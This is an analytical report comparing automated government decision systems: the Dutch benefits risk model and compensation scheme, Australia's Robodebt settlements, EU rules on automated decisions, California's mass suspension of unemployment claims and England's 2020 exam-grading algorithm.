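Amnesty described the model as a discriminatory "black box" because neither applicants nor officials could see why it had given somebody a high score. The official records largely support this. Toeslagen's data specialists could read the scorecards, but the officials who handled the cases did not know the reasons for a score and so could not explain them to parents. The Data Protection Authority had already ruled that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory. These findings do not establish that the model caused most of the wrongful debts. It selected applications for checking, and officials then stopped benefits and reclaimed money under rules that also applied to people the model had never selected.

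*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published by the government in January 2024, gives the outcomes of 26,054 childcare benefit cases that the model selected for manual review. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of them, lowered it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. In 4,742 cases they cut it by more than €10,000. In 6,699 of the 10,181 cases where they stopped the benefit, they had asked for documents but sent no reminder. The law required a reminder if the applicant had not replied fully.

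Officials cut or stopped the benefit in nearly two-thirds of cases, but this does not show that the model was good at finding mistakes. As in the CAF cases, the all-or-nothing rule inflated the figure, and some parents may have lost their benefit only because they had not answered a letter.

Toeslagen's 2024 study examined the narrower question of whether officials treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. Staff compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 that Toeslagen had picked for checking because the benefit was high. Where applicants had not replied fully, officials sent reminders in 71 of the model's 221 cases and 14 of the other 197, so the model's cases fared slightly better, though reminders were rare in both groups. But officials more often marked the people selected by the model for a manual check of every future change (233 against 186). The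 study found no indication that officials treated them more harshly overall.

In an appendix, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised as victims of the scandal, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. These figures exclude files that Toeslagen had included because of that recognition. The similarity suggests that the check itself caused the harm, regardless of how people were selected for it.

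The study does not fully clear the model. It deliberately sampled equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits from both groups, so it could not show whether the model's selections led to more stopped benefits. It did not assess whether any cut was justified, and for rent benefit, the comparison group later proved unsuitable. Most importantly, both groups had faced a harsh check, whereas a parent whom the model had not selected might have avoided one entirely. The model directed these checks disproportionately at single people, people on low incomes and foreigners.

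By January 2024 the compensation agency had recognised 5,439 of the people selected by the model as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. This total combines 4,451 people from childcare selections and 988 from rent selections, so anyone selected for both is counted twice. By April 2025 the agency had recognised about 42,000 parents in all. The dates differ, but on these figures the model had selected roughly one victim in eight. There is no record that it selected the rest between 2014 and 2019.

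Even for the 5,439, the records show an overlap but do not show that the model caused harm. A parent could have lost a year's benefit in a CAF investigation and had a separate application selected by the model. But the model may also have affected people whom it never selected for a manual check. Toeslagen's screening team, which assessed tips about fraud, added the risk scores to its files and could share them with CAF investigators. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations did not use the model, and had to correct this four months later. Toeslagen also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections, and in its own inquiries after tips about terrorist financing. The consultancy PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use had not directly led officials to correct or stop benefits. The records for 2013 are also incomplete, so nobody can reliably say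 how many people the model harmed.

The government closed its research into the model in July 2025, according to a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) about another of the tax authority's data systems. The Data Protection Authority had criticised the research into that other system for looking only at financial harm. It argued that any distinction without an objective justification is discriminatory, even if it only means that somebody has to answer extra questions. By this standard, the citizenship indicator discriminated against every foreign applicant whose score it raised, including those who never lost any benefit.

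## Repayment, responsibility and new rules in both countries

After late 2019 both governments had to find the people they had wronged and pay them back. Australia could search its own records, because every debt based solely on income averaging was unlawful. The Netherlands had no such test, so someone had to read each parent's file to find out whether they had lost a year's benefit because of the all-or-nothing rule, a group investigation or a biased official, or had never been entitled to it.

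### Refunds and two settlements in Australia

On 29 May 2020 the Australian government announced it would refund about A$721 million to about 373,000 people, and it began paying in July. It did not ask them to prove their debts were wrong.

The refunds did not compensate people for the other harm the debts had caused. A class action that began in November 2019 sought that compensation and led to a first settlement, of about A$112 million, in June 2021. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members received the money in 2022. Split equally among the 381,000 people who had paid an unlawful debt, it would have come to less than A$300 each.

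The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the government had not handed over during the class action. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. They argued that the documents supported a more serious claim, *misfeasance in public office*. An official commits misfeasance by knowingly or recklessly acting unlawfully, while knowing that the act will probably harm someone or not caring whether it does.

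The two sides reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. A company that helped finance the appeal receives A$35 million of the compensation. About 116,000 people registered for a share of the rest, which would be roughly A$3,800 each if divided equally.

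Most of them can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, so their shares will differ. People who paid an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without evidence, unless a later recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as they had paid. People excluded by that recalculation, and people who never paid anything, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. People who received a Robodebt letter but whose debts DHS calculated from their own figures get nothing. Any money left over goes back to the government.

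An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment. It covers financial losses beyond the refunded debt, up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, and up to A$20,000 for other personal harm that followed from a financial loss or physical injury. Aggravated damages have no cap. People who became ill because of a relative's or partner's death can claim only through an individual assessment.

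The assessments take until 2028 because Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the class action and now administers the settlement, must assess every claim before it can set the final amounts. Claimants describe their losses and provide supporting evidence, and the firm may ask for more documents or an interview. Once it has assessed every claim, it compares the results for consistency and sends out preliminary decisions. Claimants then have 60 days to ask for a reassessment. If the total exceeds the money left after the fixed payments, the firm must reduce all the assessed payments in proportion. Simple claims therefore take about as long as complicated ones. On the evidence before the court, claimants will probably receive close to the full assessed value.

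Beach expected all fixed payments to go out by February 2027 and all assessed payments by the end of July 2028. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and the first assessed payments in mid-2028. The two forecasts for assessed payments are compatible if most people are paid in a single round.

By 6 March 2026 the court had received 467 objections. One objector argued that people in severe hardship had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records, and now had to prove their harm. This resembles the original complaint about DHS's demands for old payslips. People who accept the A$1,750 payment largely avoid this problem. Another objector said vulnerable people might not realise that they had to register for the second settlement, because the first had not required it. The 116,000 who registered are little more than a quarter of the 433,000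 people with unlawful debts. Nobody knows how many of the others chose not to register and how many didn't understand the notice.

The government has also promised that compensation will not reduce people's benefits. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* announces laws that exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Recipients still have to tell Services Australia about changes to their bank balances, which can affect their benefits in other ways.

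### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government at first expected several thousand victims. In December 2020 it promised each victim at least €30,000, and by April 2021 more than 31,000 parents had registered. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo on CAF 11 that Toeslagen's managers set aside, became the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation in late 2024. Her progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), records 69,577 registrations by the end of 2025. The recovery agency had by then recognised 43,753 of these parents as victims and paid at least €30,000 to 43,301.

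The agency first did a quick check for each parent, which was enough to award the €30,000 in a clear case. In the full review that followed, a case handler wrote down the parent's account, searched the tax authority's systems for what had happened each year, and explained the result in person and in writing. The agency then added 25 per cent of the sum the parent had wrongly lost, and €500 for every half-year the problems had lasted.

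Many parents received the €30,000 minimum because their calculated compensation was lower. For example, a parent who lost €10,000 and waited ten years would get €2,500 under one rule and €10,000 under the other. Adding the original €10,000 brings the total to €22,500, so the parent would receive €30,000 instead. Of the 43,674 recognised parents whose reviews were complete, 26,532 received no more than the minimum. The average payment was €40,418.

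The reviews were slow to start. Officials had finished 1,607 by April 2021 and about 20,400 by the end of 2022, and they completed almost all the rest by the end of 2025. The full review found about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had not recognised, a third of all recognised parents. By the end of 2025, parents had filed 19,903 objections to the various decisions, of which 11,200 were closed. The agency agreed at least partly with the parent in 37 per cent of the objections it formally decided.

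The remaining work mostly concerns parents whose losses went beyond these payments, such as the loss of a home or business. A committee used to assess these claims one at a time. In a letter of 3 July, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), Palmen estimates that this method would have taken another ten to twenty years. The government expects about 26,000 claims. Each can cover ten years of a family's life, and it is hard to prove that the benefit debt caused a divorce, an illness or a bankruptcy.

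The government therefore moved most claims to two quicker routes that use standard amounts for common kinds of harm. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, or enter their losses on the government website MijnHerstel. If the standard amounts do not cover their losses, parents can still ask for an individual calculation, but they must then show what caused each loss.

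So far the quicker routes have been too slow. By early July 2026, MijnHerstel had handled the cases of just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed an agreement. SGH had roughly 7,250 open claims. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September SGH was finishing about 300 claims a month and needed to finish at least 675. At 300 a month, the claims open in July would alone take about two years.

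Four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes about three times as long as MijnHerstel, which can make an offer within a month. Some also wait before SGH starts. The parliamentary questions in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026) cite a *Trouw* report that puts this wait at 180 days. Parents may prefer to tell their story to somebody outside the government that called them fraudsters, in which case improving the website will not help much.

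Parents can claim penalty payments when a decision is late. These can push an agency to handle a single case sooner, but they don't provide the staff needed to handle thousands. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the payments no longer worked as an incentive. The finance ministry accepted that its system could not cope with so many claims and that the delays had broken the law.

The target for completing financial compensation is still the end of 2027. In October 2026, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was expected to miss it, and that each further year would cost about €200 million. According to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, the operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and was expected to cost no more than €11.6 billion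 in total. Awards from the quick checks and full reviews account for only about €1.8 billion. The operation also pays off parents' debts, funds help from municipalities and compensates children, former partners and bereaved relatives.

Some of these obligations could still grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, and three members of parliament have asked questions about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Municipal support also continues, and an October bill sets out the steps and deadlines for that support more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

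### Did the Netherlands compensate the wrong people?

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 of about 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises *NRC*'s evidence from seven insiders and internal emails and memos. The dispute concerns letters that warned parents their benefit would stop and gave them a chance to respond. The recovery agency assumed the old records of these letters were incomplete. If a parent said no letter had come, the agency generally believed the parent and treated the stop as unfair. Officials had warned from the beginning that the records existed, and in early 2026 the government's internal auditors confirmed the records were accurate.

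If *NRC* is right, the state spent at least €600 million on people who did not qualify. In its July letter, the ministry calls the report incorrect and incomplete. It argues that the records show only that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, not whether the parent replied or how officials dealt with the answer. This objection is fair, because the CAF 11 parents had received letters and sent in their documents, and Toeslagen still wronged them.

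But the ministry has not shown that the figure is wrong either. It says it would have to repeat every full review to find out, and it refuses to do so because of the delay and the distress to parents. It has promised them that they can keep the money. The number of recognised parents therefore shows how many people the government agreed to compensate, but is a less certain guide to how many it harmed. Officials now consult the letter records when they handle objections and court cases.

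Australia avoided this argument by refunding debts because they were unlawful, whether or not DHS had overpaid the person. It could do this because most people had a definite sum to get back. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 was often far more than a parent had lost, so who qualified mattered much more.

### How long correction took

The table starts from the first clear warning inside each government. For the Netherlands, this is the 2012 warning to Weekers, although parliament had asked for milder treatment two years earlier.

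| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| First clear warning | Late 2014: DSS lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | October 2012: officials warn Weekers about the size of parents' debts |
| End of the practice | November 2019: no more debts based on averaging alone | 23 October 2019: the Council of State ends the all-or-nothing rule |
| First repayment to a large group | July 2020 | December 2019, to the CAF 11 parents |
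| Expected last payment | End of July 2028 | After the end of 2027, the official target |
| Time from warning to end of the practice | About 5 years | 7 years |
| Time from warning to last payment | About 13½ years | More than 15 years |

In Australia, a person who received a debt based on averaged income in September 2016 and did not contest it would have waited almost four years for a refund. If the same person has asked for an individual assessment, the compensation will arrive nearly twelve years after the debt notice. The CAF 11 parents, who were among the first to be compensated in the Netherlands, waited more than five and a half years from the decision to stop their benefits until the first compensation.

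Most of the time between the end of the practices and the last payment has gone into assessing how much harm each person suffered, which takes longer than the single decision needed to cancel a debt. Many people would have avoided that harm entirely if the Australian government had stopped Robodebt in early 2017, when DHS's own lawyer called the argument for averaging weak.

### Who lost office

Several politicians lost their posts over the Dutch scandal. Snel resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left immediately, and Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But Rutte led the next government with the same coalition parties. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* argues that the cabinet's resignation changed little, because the politicians who had demanded toughness on benefit fraud remained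 in power.

No Australian minister resigned over Robodebt. The government that had run it lost the election of May 2022, before the Royal Commission began. Campbell resigned from a senior defence post in July 2023, shortly after the commission reported. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the Commissioner could not penalise those who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former officials could also face a formal disciplinary finding.

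No minister or official is known to have been convicted in either country. The Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two Australian officials but did not refer them for prosecution. In the Netherlands, the finance ministry reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020, on suspicion of discrimination and of knowingly demanding money that people did not owe. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. The data protection fines were imposed on the finance minister as head of the ministry, so the money went from one part of the state to another.

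The second Australian settlement also ended the best chance for a court to decide whether officials had knowingly broken the law. The misfeasance claim concerned four senior positions at DHS and one at DSS. Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the government liable for its officials' actions, but harder to prove what each official had known or intended. He thought the case was stronger for the period after 2017, when the problems were widely known. The settlement gave people money without years of further litigation.

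### What Australia has changed

Two of the Royal Commission's 57 numbered recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 is for the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Under the same recommendation, people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is for the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

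The government accepted both in November 2023. It could do so without promising to legislate, because each recommendation was only to "consider" something. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes that the closest thing to a national framework at the time was a set of eight voluntary principles. A narrower rule became law in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal departments, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of personal information they use in them. This meets part of the demand for plain explanations, but it does not give anyone a new right of review or require an agency to publish its rules. The Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation on the broader framework in November 2024.

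Publishing the OCI's business rules in 2016 would have shown lawyers at once that it averaged income whenever better figures were missing, so they would not have had to piece this together from their clients' debts. But publication would not have given anyone the power to stop the error. Carney and Hanks had both explained the legal defect by July 2017, and DHS carried on for more than two years afterwards.

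An auditing body might have had that power, depending on its mandate. Recommendation 17.2 would have it examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use. It would probably have noticed that people misunderstood the OCI's questions. The list omits the lawfulness of decisions, which was Robodebt's central problem, so the law creating the body would need to add it.

According to the Parliament of Australia, the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, wanted people to audit random samples of automated decisions, with particular attention to groups that have trouble getting legal help. Such an audit could have compared averaged debts with payslips, as Glenn suggested in 2017. Unlike an appeal or a complaint, it would also have covered people who had never replied to DHS.

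Several of the Royal Commission's other recommendations would have interrupted Robodebt more directly, although they do not mention computers:

- Officials would have to attach legal advice about the need for new legislation to a Cabinet proposal. Ministers would then have seen the DSS lawyers' warning in March 2015.
- Departments would have three months to finalise a draft legal advice or record why they had not. This would have prevented DSS from quietly leaving the 2018 Clayton Utz advice in draft.
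- The tribunal would publish first-tier decisions that raise important legal questions, so other members and recipients could have read Carney's ruling in 2017.
- Departments would have a legal duty to help the ombudsman, who would also gain a stronger power to obtain information.
- Where the law allows, Services Australia would not collect a debt while somebody was disputing it. Ms C would not have heard from a debt collector while she waited for her reassessment.

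Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024 and restored an advisory council that monitors administrative law, as the Royal Commission had also recommended. These changes address how information reached the people who could act on it, but they cannot make an agency apply a ruling to everyone it affects if its managers treat each loss as an isolated case.

### Dutch and European rules

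In 2020 the Dutch parliament amended the benefits law to include the hardship clause that the cabinet had rejected in 2004. Toeslagen and the courts can no longer argue, as they did until 2019, that the law leaves them no choice. The clause would have helped a parent who lost €10,000 over a missing €300, but it would have done less for the parents in CAF 11, because stopping their benefits without individual grounds was already unlawful.

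The system of advances and reclaims remains. Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) puts this year's payments at about €22 billion, to more than six million households. The ministry expects no major reform soon, only smaller steps to reduce the number of reclaims. Since June 2026, new decisions have shown how Toeslagen calculated the benefit. Parents can therefore spot a wrong income figure or number of hours, but a parent accused of incomplete paperwork also needs to know which document is missing.

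After the scandal, the Dutch government announced a compulsory public register of the algorithms that public bodies use, and human rights assessments before those bodies start using a system. The register opened in December 2022, but publication was voluntary. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government. It found that only 5 per cent of them were in the register and that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half.

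A complete entry for Toeslagen's risk classification model in a register of algorithms would have shown that the model used Dutch citizenship as an indicator. Publication alone might still not have been enough, since the deputy ombudsman had asked about the indicator in 2013 and largely accepted the explanation. The register also would not have listed the all-or-nothing rule or the decision to stop the CAF 11 parents' benefits, because people made and applied both.

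In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to find people at high risk of fraud. The court ruled that the system violated the right to private life. OpenGlobalRights welcomed the judgment but pointed out that the government was already proposing another law to allow wider data sharing. Parliament passed that law in 2024.

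The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where a national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Had Robodebt operated in the EU, this rule would have covered the OCI's decisions about people who did not reply. DHS avoided the question of legal authority for five years, but under Article 22 it would have had to point to a law that allowed these decisions.

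Toeslagen's model is a harder case, because an official made the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A parent might similarly argue that a high risk score was itself an important decision, since a new applicant received no money until the check was over. But officials did not see the score and often left the benefit unchanged, so the model did not determine the final amount. The regulation's general requirements to process data lawfully and fairly were more useful. The Data Protection Authority relied on them when it ruled against the citizenship indicator, though Toeslagen had already stopped using it.

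The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk the AI systems that authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it properly. Before using it, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The body must also tell the people concerned that the system is being used. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

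These duties correspond to many of the faults in the Dutch model, including its unevenly selected training data and officials' inability to explain why it had selected a case. Because the model's purpose was to predict which applications were incorrect, Toeslagen would probably have struggled to argue that the model only selected files for checking and did not assess entitlement.

The Act is the stricter law, but it would probably not cover Robodebt, the more automated of the two schemes. The Act's definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The OCI ran on rules of this kind.

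The Act originally set the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for benefit systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest. As adopted, the Act also gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems they already use comply, unless they significantly change the design before then.

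## Automated decisions made in an emergency: California and England in 2020

Robodebt and the Dutch fraud investigations began outside any emergency, and officials in both countries had time to take legal advice, test their methods and act on complaints. California and England had much less time during the pandemic in 2020. California had to pay millions of people who had suddenly lost their jobs, while criminals filed claims in stolen names. England had to award grades to pupils whose exams the government had cancelled.

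### The surge in claims and fraud in California

California's unemployment rate rose from 4.3 per cent in February 2020 to 16.2 per cent in April, according to the California State Auditor (2021). The Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment insurance, could not cope with the claims that followed. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the legislature's nonpartisan advisers, the Legislative Analyst's Office, says that fewer than 1 per cent of callers reached a member of staff and that each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail.

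The federal government had meanwhile created a temporary benefit for self-employed people, whom unemployment insurance does not normally cover. To get the money out quickly, it required less proof of identity and earnings than the ordinary scheme. By January 2021 the programme had paid nearly US$45 billion in California, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021), but nobody knew how much of it had gone to criminals.

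EDD made the fraud easier early in the pandemic by removing an alert that stopped payment when the department could not confirm a claimant's identity. It mistakenly believed that other checks would catch the same claims. The California State Auditor found that EDD paid US$1 billion on questionable claims before it restored the alert in August. Federal inspectors had warned EDD about fraud in May. The Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) quotes the auditor's finding that EDD then took about four months to automate a key anti-fraud measure.

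Some of EDD's later measures worked quickly. In September it stopped automatically approving federal claims for past weeks, which blocked more than 980,000 suspect claims, according to EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021). In October it began sending new applicants to ID.me, a private service that checks identity documents and photographs. LAist (2021) reported that more than 90 per cent of applications then went through automatically, although the new check also kept out many people who were entitled to benefits.

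EDD eventually estimated that it had lost about US$20 billion to fraud, 94 per cent of it in the federal programmes. It attributed the remaining US$1.3 billion to the state's own scheme, but the Legislative Analyst's Office thought this estimate was too high and that the figure might have been as low as US$100 million.

### The suspension of 1.4 million claims

In December 2020 EDD hired Thomson Reuters, whose Pondera software looks for signs of fraud, to screen nearly 10 million claims that EDD had already accepted.

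EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), a privacy group's filing with the Federal Trade Commission, describes the software using documents from another customer, the District of Columbia. The software compares claims with government and commercial records and raises an alert when it finds something unusual. It then gives each household a score from 0 to 100, based partly on the number and seriousness of the alerts. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* lists some patterns the software can detect for California, such as a home, email or internet address shared by several claimants. These can indicate a criminal filing many claims, but four flatmates who all lost restaurant jobs would also share a home address and an internet connection.

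The software flagged 3.5 million claims, according to a state announcement in TPG Online Daily. EDD had already disqualified about 1.9 million of these and suspended 1.4 million others. ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reports that many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve. EDD began sending notices on 6 January. To get their money back, most people had to prove their identity through ID.me.

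The District of Columbia's documents describe an alert as a sign that a case may "warrant further review". California stopped payments before reviewing the claims. This turned risk selection into an automated decision, because no official had judged the individual claims first.

In September, a team appointed by the governor had told EDD to consider how any anti-fraud measure would affect honest claimants, and EDD had marked that recommendation as completed. In late January, the Legislative Analyst's Office still could not tell what criteria had determined the suspensions or who had ordered them.

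By 18 February, about 409,000 of the 1.1 million people EDD had told to verify their identity had done so. Another 454,000 had never opened the email, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. EDD eventually confirmed 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims as legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office says these people went without benefits for several weeks. The February count suggests that roughly 190,000 of them waited more than seven weeks.

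### How much fraud the suspension prevented

EDD credits the Thomson Reuters software with stopping 703,378 fraudulent claims worth US$6.1 billion in 2020, and another 247,220 worth US$4.4 billion in 2021. It began using the software only in December 2020, so the 2020 figures must come almost entirely from the mass screening.

These estimates are probably too high. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that EDD's estimate of fraud in the state scheme counted everyone who had not confirmed their identity. Many of those people had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to upload their documents. In February 2021 EDD classed only 67,000 of the 1.1 million claims as known or suspected fraud.

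The software's supposed accuracy rate of 46 per cent, which EPIC cites, has the same problem. It is the share of the 1.1 million claims that EDD never confirmed as legitimate, so it includes everyone who did not reply, whether or not they committed fraud. Even if all of them had, more than half of the people whose payments stopped were innocent. A list with that accuracy can be a good guide to whom to check first, but it is a poor reason to stop paying everyone on it.

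The Legislative Analyst's Office thought EDD should have warned people and given them three weeks to prove their identity before stopping any payments. Claimants were due an average of about US$630 a week, including a US$300 federal supplement. Three more weeks of payments on the 500,000 unconfirmed claims would have cost at most about US$945 million, some of which criminals would have kept. Over the same three weeks, the suspension withheld about US$1.1 billion from the 600,000 people who were entitled to it. They could get the money later, but they were unemployed and had rent to pay in the meantime.

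The suspension also came late. By the end of January 2021, EDD had confirmed that it had already made at least US$11.4 billion in fraudulent payments. KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022) reports that EDD's director, Nancy Farias, later told legislators the state had stopped US$120 billion in attempted fraud over the two years. By EDD's own figures, the Thomson Reuters software accounts for less than a tenth of that. Other measures, including checks on new claims before payment, stopped most of it.

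### How England replaced its exams

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams in England. They included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18. University places depend largely on A-level grades. Williamson still wanted pupils to receive grades, with a spread similar to that of earlier years.

The exams regulator, Ofqual, explains its solution in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). For every pupil in every subject, schools submitted the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual trusted the rankings more because research shows that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

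The predicted grades were generous. Teachers gave 13.9 per cent of A-level entries the top grade, A*, compared with 7.7 per cent in 2019, and 65 per cent a B or better, compared with 51.1 per cent. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had imagined how each pupil would do on a good day. Some schools had also been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils at the stricter ones. Any method that kept results close to earlier years therefore had to lower many of the teachers' grades.

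Ofqual's model decided how many pupils at each school could receive each grade. For a given grade, it calculated

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *c* is the percentage of the school's pupils who had achieved that grade or better in recent years. The model predicted from national patterns what percentage of this year's pupils would achieve it, given their earlier exam results (*q*), and made the same prediction for the school's past pupils (*p*). If this year's group was stronger, *q* was higher than *p* and the school received more good grades. The adjustment counted for less if many pupils had no earlier results on record, which is what *r* measures.

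In Ofqual's example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had achieved a B or better. The 2020 group was somewhat stronger, so the model predicted 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or about 47.5 per cent. The school had 35 pupils in the subject, so the 17 their teachers had ranked highest received at least a B. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries across the country to keep the national results in line with its predictions.

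For a class of ordinary size, the model did not use the teachers' predicted grades at all.

### Why a strong pupil could lose out

Suppose 60 pupils at a school have taken a subject over the past three years and none has earned a grade above B. This year 20 pupils take it, and as a group their earlier exam results are similar to those of the previous 60.

| Grade | Past pupils | Grades available this year | Pupils who receive them, by rank |
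|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0 | none |
| A | 0 | 0 | none |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
| C | 24 | 8 | 3–10 |
| D | 24 | 8 | 11–18 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 19–20 |

The teachers expect the pupil they rank first to get an A*, but the model gives her a B because that is the highest grade available at her school.

Excellent GCSE results would help her only a little. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 78.6 per cent of pupils with GCSE results in the top tenth achieve at least an A, compared with 3.8 per cent of those in the sixth tenth. If she is in the top tenth and replaces a pupil from the sixth, the predicted share of her group of 20 achieving at least an A rises by a twentieth of the difference, or 3.7 percentage points. That is three-quarters of a pupil, which rounds up to one A. The same calculation for an A* gives about a third of a pupil, which rounds down to none. She would receive an A before the national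 adjustment, although 36.1 per cent of pupils with GCSE results like hers achieve an A*.

The model might predict this school's results quite well overall and still be wrong about her. Ofqual tested its method on 2019 data and found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade of the real result. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade, and the test excluded schools with fewer than ten pupils in a subject.

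Small classes needed different treatment because their results vary so much from year to year. In a class of five, one unusually good pupil changes the share of top grades by 20 percentage points. The model therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, a figure that took account of both the 2020 class and earlier ones. Ofqual reasonably argued that no statistical model could reliably predict the results of very small groups, but teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small classes had an advantage. The pupil in the example might well have kept her A* if she had been in a class of five.

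### Four days in August

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered almost 40 per cent of teachers' assessments, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades matched the teacher's assessment or differed from it by one grade. The two figures are compatible because most of the reductions were by a single grade.

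The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that hardly anyone had reviewed individual results before they were issued. The exam regulators had expected appeals to correct the mistakes, but universities were deciding on places that same day. Ofqual had checked whether the model disadvantaged particular groups, and the gaps between richer and poorer pupils had not widened, but this did not help a pupil whose grade was two below what her teachers expected. The Office for Statistics Regulation thought the exam regulators should have foreseen such cases and reviewed them in advance.

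On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review of the models, and over the following days pupils protested in London. On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual and Williamson abandoned the model. Pupils would receive the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's, as Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) confirmed on 20 August. Scotland had withdrawn its model on 11 August, a week after publishing its results, and Wales and Northern Ireland also went back to teachers' grades.

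The reversal brought back the uneven and generous grading the model was meant to correct. Pupils at schools that had predicted cautiously now competed for places with pupils at less cautious schools, and results rose far more than in any normal year. A new grade also could not guarantee a place on a course that had since filled up. The speed of the original work was still an achievement, as schools submitted more than five million grades and rankings by early June and pupils had results in time for the new university year.

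### Why England reversed sooner

England corrected its grades in four days, while wrongly suspended Californians waited weeks and Robodebt's victims waited years. California never cancelled the suspensions as a group, so each person had to get their own claim restored.

English pupils could see at once that something was wrong, because they knew how they had done in practice exams and what their teachers expected. Journalists quickly found pupils whose results were far lower. In California, honest people's suspended accounts looked the same as criminals'. Nearly four weeks after the suspension, the Legislative Analyst's Office wrote that it was too soon to say how many legitimate claims EDD had suspended. The state could find out only as people got through the identity check, so the backlog delayed both their payments and the count of wrongly suspended claims.

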